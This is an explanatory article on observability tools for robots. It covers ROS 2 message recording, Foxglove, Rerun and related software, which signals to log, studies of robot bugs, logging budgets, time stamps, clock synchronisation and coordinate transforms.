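# Observability tools for robots: recording and inspecting what a robot perceives and decides

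## What observability means for a robot

Observability is how well people can work out a system's internal state from its outputs and records. Engineers make a robot observable by recording and displaying data such as camera images, laser scans, position estimates and motor commands, so that they can establish what the robot perceived, what it decided and why it acted. The tools range from RViz, a 3D viewer for the open-source Robot Operating System (ROS), to commercial platforms such as Foxglove, which store recordings from many robots and let a team search and replay them.

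Suppose a delivery robot in a warehouse stops halfway down an aisle and stays there. Its text log holds one relevant line, "obstacle ahead, stopping", and nobody on the floor can see an obstacle. At least five faults would produce this behaviour and this line:

- Sensor: sunlight on a polished floor gives the laser scanner false readings.
- Perception: the sensor data is fine, but the object detector labels a shadow as a person.
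- Position estimate: the robot's estimate of its own position is half a metre off, so a shelf on its map lies across its route.
- Planner: the program that picks the route keeps so wide a safety margin that it treats a passable gap as blocked.
- Timing: a person did cross the aisle, some seconds ago, and the planner is still working from the old data.

The case is invented, but faults like these are ordinary. *Defining observability for robotics*, published by Formant, which sells software for robot fleets, lists several similar ones from customers. One mobile robot could no longer find its position after an office floor plan changed. An object classifier failed in unforeseen lighting. A collision shifted a camera, which spoiled the estimates that depended on it. Each fault needs a different repair, and an engineer cannot tell from the log line which one to make.

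### From control theory to robots

Rudolf Kalman introduced the term "observability" in 1960 in control theory, the mathematics of steering machines. IEEE's *Observability* defines a system as observable if any two different starting states lead, within a finite time, to outputs that an observer can tell apart.

A cart on a straight track, for example, has a state x with two entries, position and velocity. Its motion follows dx/dt = Ax + Bu, where u is the push of the motor, and its sensor gives y = Cx. A linear system with n state variables is observable exactly when the matrix made by stacking the rows of C, CA, and so on up to CAⁿ⁻¹ has rank n. For the cart, n is 2 and A has the rows (0, 1) and (0, 0).

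With a sensor that measures position, C = (1, 0) and CA = (0, 1). These rows are independent, so the rank is 2 and an observer can recover both position and velocity. With a wheel sensor that measures only velocity, C = (0, 1) and CA = (0, 0), so the rank is 1. Two carts that start ten metres apart and move alike then give identical readings, so no computation on those readings can tell them apart. In *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, Kalman (1963) proved more generally that the relation between a linear system's inputs and outputs determines only the part of the system that is both completely observable and completely controllable.

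Web engineers borrowed the term "observability" and use it more loosely. The *Observability primer* from OpenTelemetry, a project that supplies code for instrumenting software, describes observability as the ability to ask questions about a system from outside, including unanticipated ones, without knowing its inner workings. The answers come from three kinds of data. A log is a time-stamped text message. A metric is a number aggregated over a period, such as the error rate per minute. A trace records the path of a single request through several services, for example from a web page through a gateway to a database, and the time spent at each step. By the primer's standard, a system has enough instrumentation when developers can find a fault without adding more.

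Macneil, Foxglove's co-founder and chief executive, uses Kalman's wording in *Robotics Observability*, a talk at the 2023 ROSCon conference. Macneil defines observability as the ability to determine a system's internal state from its observable outputs, and describes this as understanding how robots "sense, think, and act". In control theory, the observer is usually an algorithm that estimates the state from sensor readings while the machine runs. Macneil's observer is an engineer, perhaps working days later, who can recover only what somebody chose to save, so even a robot that tracks its own position perfectly may leave no record of it.

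Logs, metrics and traces would help little with the robot in the aisle. Programmers write log lines for events they foresee, and each line records the software's conclusion without the evidence for it. A metrics dashboard could show that this robot stops four times as often as its neighbours, but a dirty lens and a bad map could produce the same count. Traces fit badly because a robot's planner acts on the newest data from several sensors, all arriving at different rates, rather than serving separate requests. The decisive facts are also often geometric, and a pair of coordinates means little to a reader until visualization software draws it on the map, next to the laser points and the camera image from the same instant.

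Formant calls text logs and metrics a good start but says robots also need maps, video, poses (positions with orientations) and point clouds (sets of 3D points that a laser scanner or depth camera measures). Macneil writes that server tools such as Grafana and Datadog do not handle images and 3D data, and that RViz suits work on a prototype but has no cloud-based workflow for a team with many robots.

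Both companies sell the kind of product they say is missing, so their claims deserve some skepticism. Formant overstates the point when it says that web tools fall short in all its examples. In one, a software bug made a motor overheat, and an ordinary temperature graph would show the overheating, if not the bug. But we don't have to rely on a vendor's word for the perception and position faults, because neither the shadow nor the misplaced shelf appears in any line of text or single number that the robot would normally produce.

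### From camera to motor

A robot stack is the robot's software, from sensor drivers through perception and planning to motor control. Following one camera image through the stack helps show where evidence is missing. Many stacks run on ROS 2, the current generation of ROS, which *ros2probe* (2026) describes as the de facto standard in modern robotics. A ROS 2 application consists of nodes, program components with distinct jobs, and ROS 2 carries messages between them.

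The camera driver is a node. Perhaps thirty times a second, it reads a picture from the camera and publishes it on a topic, a named stream that any other node can subscribe to. This topic might be called /camera/image. Each message follows a schema, which defines fields such as a time stamp, the picture's height and width, and the pixel data. Without the schema, a reader cannot reliably decode the message's bytes.

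A detector node subscribes to /camera/image, runs a neural network on each picture and publishes what it finds on its own topic, such as "person, 2.0 m ahead" with a confidence score. It doesn't pass the image further along this path. The rest of the chain consists of much smaller messages, each computed from earlier ones.

The distance of 2.0 m is measured from the camera. Every measurement belongs to a coordinate frame, a reference position and orientation, and the planner needs this one in the map's frame. If the camera is 0.4 m in front of the robot's centre, the object is 2.4 m ahead of the centre. A localisation node, which compares laser scans with a stored map, estimates that the robot is at (10.0, 5.0) and facing along the x axis, so the object's estimated position is (12.4, 5.0). A ten-degree error in the estimated heading would shift that position about 0.4 m to one side, which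 could put the corner of a shelf in the aisle on the map.

The planner node combines the object, the map and the robot's pose, and publishes a velocity command, which consists of a forward speed and a turning rate. The usual message type is Twist, according to the ROS documentation's instructions for driving a robot by hand from Foxglove. In the stopped robot, both values are zero. A motor controller turns the command into wheel speeds and then into electric current. The policy is the part of the software that maps observations to actions. Here the planner's rules do this, though engineers mostly use the word "policy" when a neural network does it.

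This design makes a robot comparatively easy to inspect, because a recorder or viewer can join as another subscriber without any changes to the detector. The extra subscriber puts some load on the robot, and according to *ros2probe*, no existing tool has resolved this. With the topics saved, an engineer can trace the zero velocity back to the object at (12.4, 5.0), then to the detector's "person", and then to an image containing a shadow.

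### Modular stacks and learned policies

In a modular stack like this, separate nodes do separate jobs and pass on their intermediate results as messages with named fields and known units. Other robots replace most of these nodes with one learned policy. One example is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the cup on the tray", and outputs movements of the robot's arm.

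Such a network also has intermediate results, called activations, which are the numbers each layer produces on the way from image to movement. No schema gives them names or units. They may contain nothing that corresponds to "person, 2.0 m ahead", and if they do, that information may be spread over thousands of numbers.

If the robot in the aisle ran on a learned policy, a recording of its inputs and outputs would still show false readings in the sensor data and late messages in the time stamps. But the policy would combine perception, position estimation and planning in one computation, so an engineer could no longer tell from the messages which of them had failed.

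The learned policy is observable in Kalman's sense, because its activations are all in the computer's memory and software can copy them exactly. Often an engineer doesn't need to copy them during the run, and can recompute them afterwards from the same network, inputs and random numbers, up to small rounding differences between machines. But people lack a way to interpret the activations. The cart has a different problem, because its position can't be recovered from its velocity sensor alone.

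The contrast between modular stacks and learned policies is also less clear in practice. The detector in a modular stack is usually a neural network, so its message records that it found a person but not why. A robot with a learned policy commonly keeps a conventional motor controller underneath, and a recorder can save that controller's ordinary messages.

### How the tools developed

The ROS tools came first. The program rosbag saves the messages on chosen topics to a file called a bag, and RViz draws 3D data such as point clouds and robot poses, as InfoQ's *Alternatives to RViz for Visualising Robotics Data Presented* (2019) explains. Small single-purpose programs followed, with separate ones for plots, camera images and log messages.

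Engineers at the self-driving car company Cruise had to install a full development environment and arrange the windows of separate programs by hand, according to the Cruise engineer Esther Weon in VentureBeat's *Cruise open sources Webview, a tool for robotics data analysis*. A hackathon project at Cruise became Webviz, which put the views from those programs into one browser window. Cruise released it as open source in June 2019, according to Design News' *Why Autonomous Vehicle Developers Are Embracing Open Source* (2019). A member of the Cruise team wrote in the *Webviz* announcement on the ROS forum that users could drag a bag file into the browser without installing anything, and that the data stayed on their own machine.

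Former Cruise employees founded Foxglove in 2021. According to the *Foxglove Studio* launch post, the program began as a fork (a separately developed copy) of Webviz. They split from the original because Webviz was primarily an internal Cruise tool, according to the post. Studio was open source, but Foxglove's software for storing and managing recordings was closed source.

That arrangement ended on 10 March 2024, when Macneil (2024) announced in *Foxglove 2.0* that the company would merge the two products into one and stop developing the open-source edition. He argued that visualization took most of the development effort and provided most of the value to customers, and that outside contributors had supplied fewer than 1% of the commits (individual code changes). The post also describes visualization and data management as parts of one larger problem, "Robotics Observability". The term has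 thus spread in robotics partly because of how vendors position their products.

Reactions in the *Foxglove 2.0* thread on the ROS forum were mixed. One member quoted an earlier promise that "the core of Foxglove Studio will always remain free and open source". Others accepted the decision and cared more about the file format. A paying customer whose team works without internet access asked whether the desktop program would remain available. Macneil said it would, and that local files would still open offline after a first sign-in. Another developer of closed-source robotics software suggested an escrow agreement like his own, under which a third party would release the code if the company could no longer support it.

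Foxglove released the last open version of Studio, 1.87.0, in February 2024, according to *Foxglove vs. Foxglove Studio* (Banisadr, 2026). The best-known continuation is Lichtblick, which its documentation describes as a fork of Studio for automotive and robotics users. The *Lichtblick* entry in Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, dates the repository to 31 January 2024, so the fork was under way before the public announcement. Developers were still changing its code in February 2026. Banisadr, writing for Foxglove, warns that forks fall behind and take more resources to maintain than expected. The warning serves Foxglove's interests, though he concedes that the old Studio is still adequate for a single developer with local files.

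Rerun set out to solve some of the problems behind rosbag and RViz, including for people who do not use ROS, according to *Rerun*, a launch post by jleibs, a developer who had worked on ROS at the robotics lab Willow Garage. A developer adds a few logging calls to a program, and a viewer displays the images, point clouds and other data that the program sends. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported the company's seed round in March of that year, and PYMNTS covered it in *Rerun Raises $17 Million for Database Purpose-Built for Physical AI*. ("Physical AI" is the industry's name for AI that runs robots and vehicles.) The company planned to keep its open viewer and build a database to go with it, which looks much like the division Foxglove began with and gave up.

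Foxglove raised a larger sum, $40 million, in a round led by Bessemer Venture Partners. Macneil (2025) announced it on 11 November 2025 in *Robots are eating the world that software could not*. He repeated the argument he had made at ROSCon, that older platforms store and query text and time series, while robots produce video, audio and 3D data. By November 2026, Foxglove's home page advertised an "agentic data platform" on which AI agents help debug recordings and arrange displays.

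### Which parts are open source

According to Foxglove's community page, parts of Foxglove are open source, and the app itself is a commercial product with a free plan. A plain-text summary on Foxglove's site, in a copy from August 2026, still calls the product "an open-source observability platform for robotics", which does not fit the current app.

| Software | Licence |
|---|---|
| MCAP, Foxglove's file format for recordings, with its libraries | Open source (MIT) |
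| Foxglove SDK, for sending data from a program to the app or to an MCAP file | Open source (MIT) |
| Foxglove's tool for building extensions | Open source (MIT) |
| Foxglove Studio 1.x, no longer supported | Open source (Mozilla Public License 2.0) |
| Foxglove app since version 2.0, including search and data management | Closed source |
| Lichtblick | Mostly open source (Mozilla Public License 2.0) |
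| Rerun SDK and viewer | Open source (MIT and Apache 2.0) |

The MIT licence lets anyone use the code for almost any purpose, including inside a closed product. The Mozilla licence also allows commercial use, but anyone who distributes a changed version must publish the changes to the files it covers. Foxglove's own pages give different licences for MCAP. Banisadr gives it as Apache 2.0, while the repository, Foxglove's *MCAP* (2024), carries the MIT licence. The repository is the better authority, and since both licences are permissive, the difference matters little to most users.

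A robotics team that stops paying Foxglove can still read its MCAP files with the open libraries or with another viewer that supports the format. But it cannot keep a modified copy of the current app, and the open edition never included the search and fleet functions.

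## Choosing which signals to record

Few robots can save everything, so engineers have to guess, before anything goes wrong, which signals a later diagnosis will need.

The order here starts with versions and raw sensor data, because an engineer who has both can often recompute the rest. It then follows the stack from perception to the motors, and ends with the computer and the people around the robot. This order is a judgement. Studies of real robot bugs support parts of it but suggest that one signal should come earlier.

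### From software versions to human interventions

A version record identifies the software release, neural network weights and configuration files. It takes a few kilobytes per recording and shows how a working robot differs from a faulty one. Prototypes often have their own settings and even their own code versions, according to Foxglove's *Why Building a Working Robot Doesn't Guarantee Commercial Success*, and *Understanding Misconfigurations in ROS* (2024) reports that some configuration errors appear only in the field. *An Empirical Study on Fault Diagnosis in Robotic Systems* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot that stopped at a half-open door, although the gap was wide enough, because its configuration set too large a safety margin around obstacles. Without a record of that file, an engineer might well suspect the laser scanner first.

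Versions can also change during a run. *FIRA* (2026) deals with drones that update a learned model in flight. If one is lost in a crash, investigators can't tell whether an update caused the crash, so the FIRA system sends the updates to the ground along with the telemetry. The system attributed the crash to the model with 95.8% accuracy in 48 test scenarios. The model was at fault in all 48, so the figure doesn't cover crashes with other causes.

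Raw sensor data means images, laser scans and inertial readings (accelerations and turning rates) before other software has interpreted them. It shows what was in front of the robot, and engineers need it to tell a faulty sensor from a faulty detector. They can also use it to run a repaired detector on the old scene. The recording has to include the sensor's calibration. *An Empirical Study of Interaction Bugs in ROS-based Software* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug in which a camera driver used the wrong calibration to build a point cloud. A flat floor came out as a slope, which an engineer with only the point cloud would take for a real ramp.

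Perception outputs show how the software interpreted the sensor data. Detectors usually discard candidates whose confidence falls below a threshold, so a robot that hits a box may have published no detection of it. If the threshold was 0.5, the detector may have scored the box at 0.48 or never proposed it as a candidate. A lower threshold might fix the first fault but not the second, and the two look identical unless the recording includes the rejected candidates. Someone with the images and the exact network could recompute those candidates, but the list is small enough to save anyway.

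The position estimate is more useful when recorded with its uncertainty, which localisation software commonly publishes as a covariance matrix. Suppose the estimate is off by half a metre. The position alone would not show whether the localisation or the planner was at fault. If the standard deviation was 0.6 m, the localisation node correctly reported that the position was uncertain, and the planner should have allowed for it. If it was 2 cm, the localisation itself went wrong. Song and colleagues also report a robot that faced a wall with open floor behind it, but stayed where it was because its internal model had a wall behind it and no room to turn.

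The next signal to record is the chosen plan, along with the alternatives the planner rejected and why it rejected them. A zero-velocity command may mean that no route existed, or that the planner found several and rejected them all. *ASPIRE* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from simulation, in which an AI agent writes and debugs robot programs. In one task, the robot found a radio on a table but repeatedly failed to approach it. The recorded calls showed that perception had returned the radio's pose correctly, but the planner had returned errors because the target position was within about 20 cm of the table's edge, too close for its collision margin. With only the video, the agent might have rewritten the grasp, but with the recorded calls it fixed the program by trying other angles of approach.

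A robot may not move as commanded, so the recording needs both the velocity commands and the actual motion, measured by wheel encoders or joint sensors. One robot in the dataset of Song and colleagues failed to drive to its charger because the configured speed was too low to overcome friction when it carried a heavy load. The commands were correct but the wheels didn't move, so a recording without the measured motion would look normal until the robot failed to arrive. Comparing the commands with the motion can locate a fault between the command and the wheels, but may not explain it. *From control model to program* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2020) reports that drone flight logs record high-level control states and events, and that investigations often fail when the cause lies inside the control program.

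Computer load and message rates show whether the software kept up. Chen and colleagues describe a loop that kept registering a node with the ROS scheduler and removing it again, which used up much of the processor's time. Camera images would not reveal this problem. In *How is my robot?*, a talk for Bosch, Henkel (2024) points out that ROS has ready-made nodes for monitoring the computer, and that the content of diagnostic messages matters more than the technical implementation. But the standard diagnostics stream is suited to live monitoring. The aggregator keeps only the latest status for each component, and a common viewer keeps the last 30 updates, according to the ROS forum post *Why we did not extend /diagnostics?* Unless a recorder saves the stream, engineers won't be able to see a brief overnight fault there the next morning.

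Human interventions come last, though they are easy to record. They include emergency stops, remote takeovers, cancelled tasks, restarts and somebody pushing the robot out of the way. Without a record of them, remote steering looks like a series of commands that no plan explains. Chen and colleagues mention a case in which a cancel request from a user interface crashed the control module, and the robot kept moving even after it hit an obstacle. Some human causes leave no message, so an operator's timestamped note can be more useful than another sensor. In the dataset of Song and colleagues, for example, paging devices carried by hotel staff interfered with one robot and made it move uncontrollably.

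*A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) gives a similar list for humanoids: sensor data (ideally without lossy compression), behaviour state, parameters, controller variables and joint configuration, all recorded over time. The list includes neither rejected options nor human interventions. A robot with a learned policy may also need to record signals from inside the policy's network, and some laws require specific signals to be recorded.

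### What studies of robot bugs suggest

There seems to be no study that ranks these signals by how much each one helps a diagnosis. Most of the evidence is indirect: researchers collect bug reports and count the causes. Song and colleagues did this for 398 bugs that caused failures at run time. Of these, 135 came from a public collection of ROS bugs and 263 from a company that makes delivery and hotel robots. The two sources differ a good deal:

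| Cause | Public ROS projects | Company's robots |
|---|---|---|
| Software implementation | 66% | 41% |
| System configuration | 20% | 26% |
| Hardware faults and misuse | 10% | 17% |
| Interaction with the physical environment | 4% | 16% |

Hardware and environment together account for 14% of the public bugs and 33% of the company's. One company can't represent the industry, but a higher share at the company makes sense because people who report bugs in a public repository are mostly reporting on its code. Studies of public repositories therefore probably understate the need for raw sensor data and measured motion. The configuration share is high in both columns, which supports putting versions first.

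Chen and colleagues studied 121 bugs in the interactions between components in ten ROS projects. Of these, 83 arose between parts of the ROS software, 18 between software and hardware, and 20 between the robot and its environment. The largest specific group was wrongly connected nodes, with 23 bugs. For example, a laser driver might publish on /robot0/laser_scan while the mapping node listens to /robot0/scan. Both nodes run without an error, and a recording of message contents alone would not show the mismatch. A list of which nodes publish and subscribe to which topics would show it, so that list should be recorded along with the message rates.

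Planning is a common source of bugs in self-driving software. *A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Huai and colleagues, 2025) classified 1,331 bug fixes in Apollo and Autoware, two open-source driving systems. Path planning accounted for 22.9% of the fix patterns, the flow of data through the program for 13.6%, configuration for 7.3%, and the interpretation of sensor data for only 2.3%. The study included only fixes that changed a single file, which probably leaves out many faults between components. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) reports an earlier study of 235 bugs in openpilot, another driving system, which found 31.48% in the interface to particular car models and 25.95% in planning and control.

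The drone studies sort their bugs in yet other ways. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025) describes one study of 277 bugs in the flight-control programs ArduPilot and PX4, and another that found 168 drone-specific bugs among 569 and divided their causes into eight categories. *Avis* (2021) kept 215 of 394 reports from the same two programs and sorted them into logic errors, memory errors, bugs triggered by a sensor fault, and others. The categories differ too much for combined totals across studies to mean much.

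A more basic weakness of counting causes is that it ignores how hard each bug is to diagnose, since a common bug may be obvious from one error message and a rare one may take weeks to find. An experiment by Song and colleagues came closer to measuring the value of signals. They reproduced 23 bugs on a small delivery system with two wheeled robots and an arm, and asked five graduate students to diagnose each one within three hours, for a total of 115 tasks. The students began with text logs. If they got stuck, they received traces, which showed how messages and calls passed between nodes, and then trajectories, which showed how the robot moved through its surroundings.

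The students solved 28 of the 115 tasks (24%) from logs, another 49 once they had traces (67% in total) and 7 more with trajectories (73% in total). The paper's abstract gives 58.33% and 8.33% as improvements in the success rate, but these are shares of the 84 solved tasks. In one case, a robot moved jerkily although every node's log looked normal. The trace showed that speed commands were bypassing the node that should have smoothed them.

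These results don't prove that traces are seven times as useful as trajectories, because trajectories always came last and could help only with the 38 tasks that logs and traces had failed to solve. The students had also had more time to think by then. Their prior knowledge affected which signals they needed. For the robot that couldn't overcome friction, two students who knew about the speed setting needed only the logs, while two others needed traces. Nobody solved the case of a robot that wobbled because its model file gave the wrong centre of mass. Two students suspected the file but didn't know which value to look for.

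Even so, the gain from traces is large enough to change the order. In a modular stack, the connections between nodes and the timing of their messages belong right after the versions, well above seventh. This data is also small. The experiment didn't test raw images, confidence scores or rejected candidates separately, so it doesn't show where they belong in the order.

In *ASPIRE*, Lu and colleagues gave their AI agent a record of every perception, planning and control call, with inputs, outputs, candidate grasps and the images from just before and after the call. Average success on a set of simulated manipulation tasks rose from 14% to 62%. But the version without these records also lacked the step that tests each repair by running it, so some unknown part of the gain comes from testing. They left out the full video because too much visual material can distract the agent from the chain of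 events that led to the failure.

Much less is known about what robotics teams record in practice. *Runtime Verification and Field-based Testing for ROS-based Robotic Systems* (2024) reports that logging and playback are among the most used techniques for testing ROS systems, and that developers have to add logging hooks to their code first. Written rules tend to cover text logs. For instance, Autoware's *Console logging* guideline defines severity levels and calls for filtering out noisy messages from third-party nodes. Song and colleagues treat choosing data under a limited budget as an open research problem.

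### Lightweight, full and hybrid logging

Foxglove's *Logging strategies* describes three ways to handle that limit. One of them, lightweight logging, keeps warnings and errors, battery and system status, high-level commands with their outcomes, and basic sensors such as wheel encoders and satellite positioning. The example code reduces camera images from 30 frames a second to one. Foxglove recommends lightweight logging for long missions and for robots with little storage or bandwidth.

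Full logging, which Foxglove calls "debug logging", records every sensor at its original rate, the output of every processing stage, processor and memory use, and the internal state of the planning and control algorithms. Foxglove recommends it for development, for diagnosing a particular fault, and for missions where the team needs a complete record.

For lightweight logs, Foxglove suggests keeping the final outputs of processing chains and skipping the intermediate steps. This is sensible for filtered point clouds but not as a general rule, because rejected detections and discarded plans are also intermediate steps, and they often take little space and are crucial to explaining what the robot did.

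Hybrid logging runs the lightweight log all the time and switches to full logging when a trigger, a rule for detecting problems, fires. Foxglove considers this the best choice for many production systems. Its weakness is that the detailed record begins after the fault. If a robot swerves because of one bad laser scan and the swerve sets off the trigger, the log will show the robot recovering but not the scan that made it swerve.

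Foxglove's example code switches to detailed logging when the battery falls below 20%, but it checks the battery after deciding what to log in that cycle, so it misses the camera image and inertial reading from the moment of the trigger. It also restarts its 60-second timer in every cycle while the battery stays low, so the intended one-minute burst would continue until someone charged the robot. The code is only a teaching example, but a team that copied it could fill a disk. The usual remedy for the late start is to keep the most recent data in a buffer and save it when the trigger fires.

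Foxglove gives inconsistent advice on how long to keep logs. *Logging strategies* recommends deleting old lightweight logs and keeping debug logs longer. *Best Practices for Recording and Uploading Robotics Data* accepts keeping light telemetry indefinitely but warns against keeping heavy data for more than a month if the team uses it for only a couple of weeks. Both recommendations make sense if the detailed logs worth keeping are the ones attached to a known fault. Full-rate video from uneventful runs is the obvious thing to delete, unless the team needs it for training.

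### A data budget

Teams accept these losses because full recordings are so large. One test workload in *ros2probe* imitates a self-driving robot with four cameras, two sources of point clouds and a depth camera. The smaller log below keeps motion commands and inertial data in full, reduces each camera to one frame a second and drops the rest.

| Data | Full log (megabits per second) | Smaller log (megabits per second) |
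|---|---|---|
| Motion commands, 20 per second | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Inertial data, 200 per second | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Four compressed cameras, 30 frames per second each | 144 | 4.8 |
| Front point cloud, 20 per second | 435 | 0 |
| Rear point cloud, 20 per second | 103 | 0 |
| Depth images, 30 per second | 147 | 0 |
| Total | about 830 | about 5.6 |

The full log takes up about 374 GB an hour and the smaller one about 2.5 GB, which comes to 3 TB and 20 GB over an eight-hour shift. Point clouds and depth images make up more than four fifths of the full log. Commands and inertial data make up less than a thousandth, so there is rarely a reason to record less of them.

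An engineer can still tell from the smaller log whether the robot turned as commanded, because the inertial sensor measures the turning rate directly. Forward speed is harder to recover, because the engineer would have to add up accelerations, and the error grows with time. Wheel encoder data would solve this and add little to the log, but the workload contains none.

The smaller log has no laser scans, so nobody can use it to check whether the scanner gave false readings or to run an improved localisation program on the old scans. Most brief events in front of the cameras are lost too. If a detector mistakes a reflection for a person for a tenth of a second, a given camera has a one in ten chance of saving a frame during that time. A robot driving at 1.5 m/s and a person walking towards it at 1.4 m/s get nearly three metres closer between saved frames. Nobody can detect late or missing camera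 messages either, because the log deliberately drops 29 of every 30.

The robot stood still after it stopped in the warehouse aisle, so one frame a second is plenty to show a shadow on the floor. But sunlight in the laser scanner would leave no evidence. This workload also includes no detections, position estimates or plans, so an engineer who saw the shadow would still have to guess that the detector had reacted to it.

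Some of these add little data. A pose with its full covariance matrix takes about 350 bytes, or 0.14 megabits per second at 50 poses a second. A detector that lists 100 candidates of 50 bytes each, thirty times a second, adds 1.2 megabits per second. Measuring message rates and losses requires only each message's source, sequence number, size and arrival time. At 40 bytes for each of the 190 camera, depth and point-cloud messages per second, that adds 0.06 megabits per second. With these additions, the log would grow to about 7 megabits per second, or 3.1 GB an hour, still less than 1% of the full log. Laser scanner data is harder to include, because even one front point cloud per second would add about 22 megabits per second, three times as much as everything else in the enlarged log.

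## Recording the streams: time stamps, coordinate frames and files

A recorder subscribes to the chosen topics and writes each message to a file. To interpret the file, an engineer needs to know when a sensor took each measurement and where the sensor was then. An error in the time or the position can make a working robot look faulty.

### Measurement time, publish time and log time

Suppose a camera exposes a picture at 10.000 seconds, its driver publishes the picture at 10.030, and the recorder receives it at 10.034. An engineer needs the measurement time, 10.000, to work out where things were. The driver's processing accounts for the first 30 milliseconds of delay, and transport accounts for the last 4.

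In ROS, the measurement time usually sits inside the message, in a field called the header stamp. The file holds the other two times. MCAP's specification requires every message to have a publish time and a log time, which is when the message was recorded. If the publish time is unknown, the writer must copy the log time into it, so a transport delay of exactly zero probably means that the delay wasn't measured. ROS 2's recorder has used the send and receive times from its messaging layer since version 0.26.0 in April 2024, according to the change log in ROS Index's *rosbag2_storage_mcap*.

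These times could show whether the robot in the warehouse aisle had a timing fault. If the planner stopped the robot at 52.0 seconds because of a detection with a header stamp of 47.5, it acted on data that was 4.5 seconds old. This check only works if the detector copies the image's stamp onto its own message, because stamping the message with the current time would hide the image's age.

The image's stamp may be wrong as well. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, advises subtracting known fixed delays, such as a camera's internal processing, so that the stamp gives the moment of exposure. This requires measuring the delay first. For the navigation dataset *FoMo* (2026), the researchers filmed a stream of barcodes that each encoded the current time, then subtracted the barcode's time from the driver's time stamp and corrected for the time it took to generate the barcode.

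A rolling-shutter camera captures an image line by line, so the image has no single moment of exposure. *Boxi* (Frey, Tuna and colleagues, 2025) describes a camera that captures the first line about 15 milliseconds before the stamped time and the last line 15 milliseconds after it.

A gap between two time stamps can come from a delay or from clocks that disagree. In *Semantics of time timestamp in rostopic echo p from bagfile*, a ROS forum post, moooeeeep (2019) asked whether the 1.92 seconds between a message's header stamp and its later log time was the latency. It may have been, but a two-second disagreement between the clocks of two computers would look the same.

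The choice of time also affects what people see. Foxglove plays recordings back by log time, though its plots can use the publish time or header stamp instead. Rerun's import code keeps all three as separate timelines. In a simulation, ROS 2's recorder can use the simulator's clock. It then waits for the first clock message before writing anything, because a file that started at time zero and jumped to the simulator's time would be practically unplayable.

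### Synchronising the clocks

A robot's sensors and computers often have separate clocks. If the laser scanner's clock is 50 milliseconds ahead of the clock used for the position estimate, a robot turning at 1 radian per second has a heading error of 0.05 radians, and an object 10 metres away appears about half a metre to one side of its true position. If the robot drives straight ahead at 1.5 m/s, the same clock error shifts the object by only 7.5 cm, so the problem is easy to overlook until the robot turns. Clock errors can also make events appear in the wrong order, so that a stop command seems to come before the detection that caused it.

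The usual remedy is to synchronise the clocks over the network, with the Network Time Protocol (NTP) or the more accurate Precision Time Protocol (PTP). In PTP, a master clock sends a message at time t₁, and the device receives it at t₂ by its own clock. The device sends a message back at t₃, which reaches the master at t₄. If both messages take equally long, the device's clock is ahead by

((t₂ − t₁) − (t₄ − t₃)) / 2

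With times of 0, 51, 60 and 11 milliseconds, the device is (51 + 49) / 2 = 50 milliseconds ahead, and each message took 1 millisecond. If the outward message had taken 3 milliseconds, t₂ would be 53 and the result would be 51. Half of any difference between the two travel times becomes a clock error. Network equipment can cause such a difference. One computer on the *FoMo* robot connects through a switch without PTP support, which the researchers warn may add delay.

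The simplest alternative is to stamp data when it arrives at the main computer. According to *i2Nav-Robot* (2025), this can cause large errors, because the delay varies and calibration can't remove it. Triggering the sensors by wire gives microsecond accuracy, and PTP comes close to that. *Simultaneous Triggering and Synchronization of Sensors and Onboard Computers* (Nissov, Khedekar and Alexis, 2025) describes a low-cost system, built from readily available parts, that both triggers sensors and uses PTP to align its clock with the onboard computer's.

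The clock accuracy needed depends on the use. Frey and colleagues delayed the inertial data by various amounts and measured the effect on a program that estimates position from a laser scanner and an inertial sensor. Offsets below 5 milliseconds made almost no difference, though their summary gives a more cautious limit of 2 milliseconds. They attribute the tolerance to the inertial sensor, which reported only every 10 milliseconds. The program also continually corrects its position estimate by matching new scans against earlier ones. Software that projects laser points onto a camera image has no such correction, so the result doesn't apply to it.

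Synchronisation can also fail during a run, so its status is worth recording. *OctoSense* (2026) uses a small node that checks whether the laser scanner has locked onto the timing signal and publishes the result as a topic. The recorder in *HoloBrain-0 Technical Report* (2026) flags dropped frames and odd time stamps, so a team can repeat a bad recording while the robot is still set up.

### Placing measurements in one scene

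A transform is the rotation and shift that converts positions from one coordinate frame to another. To place a detection on the map, software chains transforms:

position on map = (robot to map at time t) × (camera to robot) × (position seen by camera)

In the warehouse example, this chain turned an object 2.0 m from the camera into the point (12.4, 5.0) on the map. The camera's mounting is fixed, but the robot's pose keeps changing, so the recording needs a stream of transforms. ROS publishes the moving ones on a topic called /tf and the fixed ones on /tf_static. For a picture taken at 10.000 seconds, the software looks up the robot's pose at that time, usually by interpolating between the transforms just before and after.

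These messages are small but numerous. In an example recording in MCAP's *Implementation Notes*, /tf accounts for 774 of 1,606 messages, or about 99 a second. Someone trimming a topic list might drop /tf for this reason, but would then be unable to show the laser scans and the map in one picture.

A missing transform is usually the easiest problem to notice, because the sensor's data doesn't appear in the scene even though its messages are in the file. The software can't complete the chain of transforms needed to place the data. A common cause is that many programs publish fixed transforms only once, at startup. If the recorder splits the run into several files and doesn't repeat those messages, only the first file contains them.

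A late transform is harder to spot because the recording still contains it, and the viewer may draw a correct scene. But the robot didn't have the transform in time, and had to wait, discard the measurement or use an old pose. The delay appears as a large gap between the transform's header stamp and its log time.

Bad calibration produces a constant error. If walls and shelves appear to swing sideways during turns and return to their places when the robot stops, the likely cause is a timing error. If they are out of place even when the robot stands still, bad calibration is more likely. An error in the sensor's mounting angle displaces objects more the farther away they are. An error of 2° displaces an object by 3.5 cm at 1 m and 35 cm at 10 m, while a 5 mm error in the sensor's position displaces it by 5 mm at any range. Frey and colleagues found that calibration shifts below 5 mm hardly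 affected position estimates, but a rotation error of 2° was enough to make the estimates diverge.

A poor calibration can go unnoticed if the robot barely moves. *Kinematic Hypothesis Context* (Lu, 2026) shows that, for a camera on a robot's wrist, a calibration error changes the predicted camera motion by an amount roughly proportional to the error times the motion. When the camera moves little between pictures, even a wrong calibration predicts the next picture well, so an engineer should check the calibration on a stretch with large turns.

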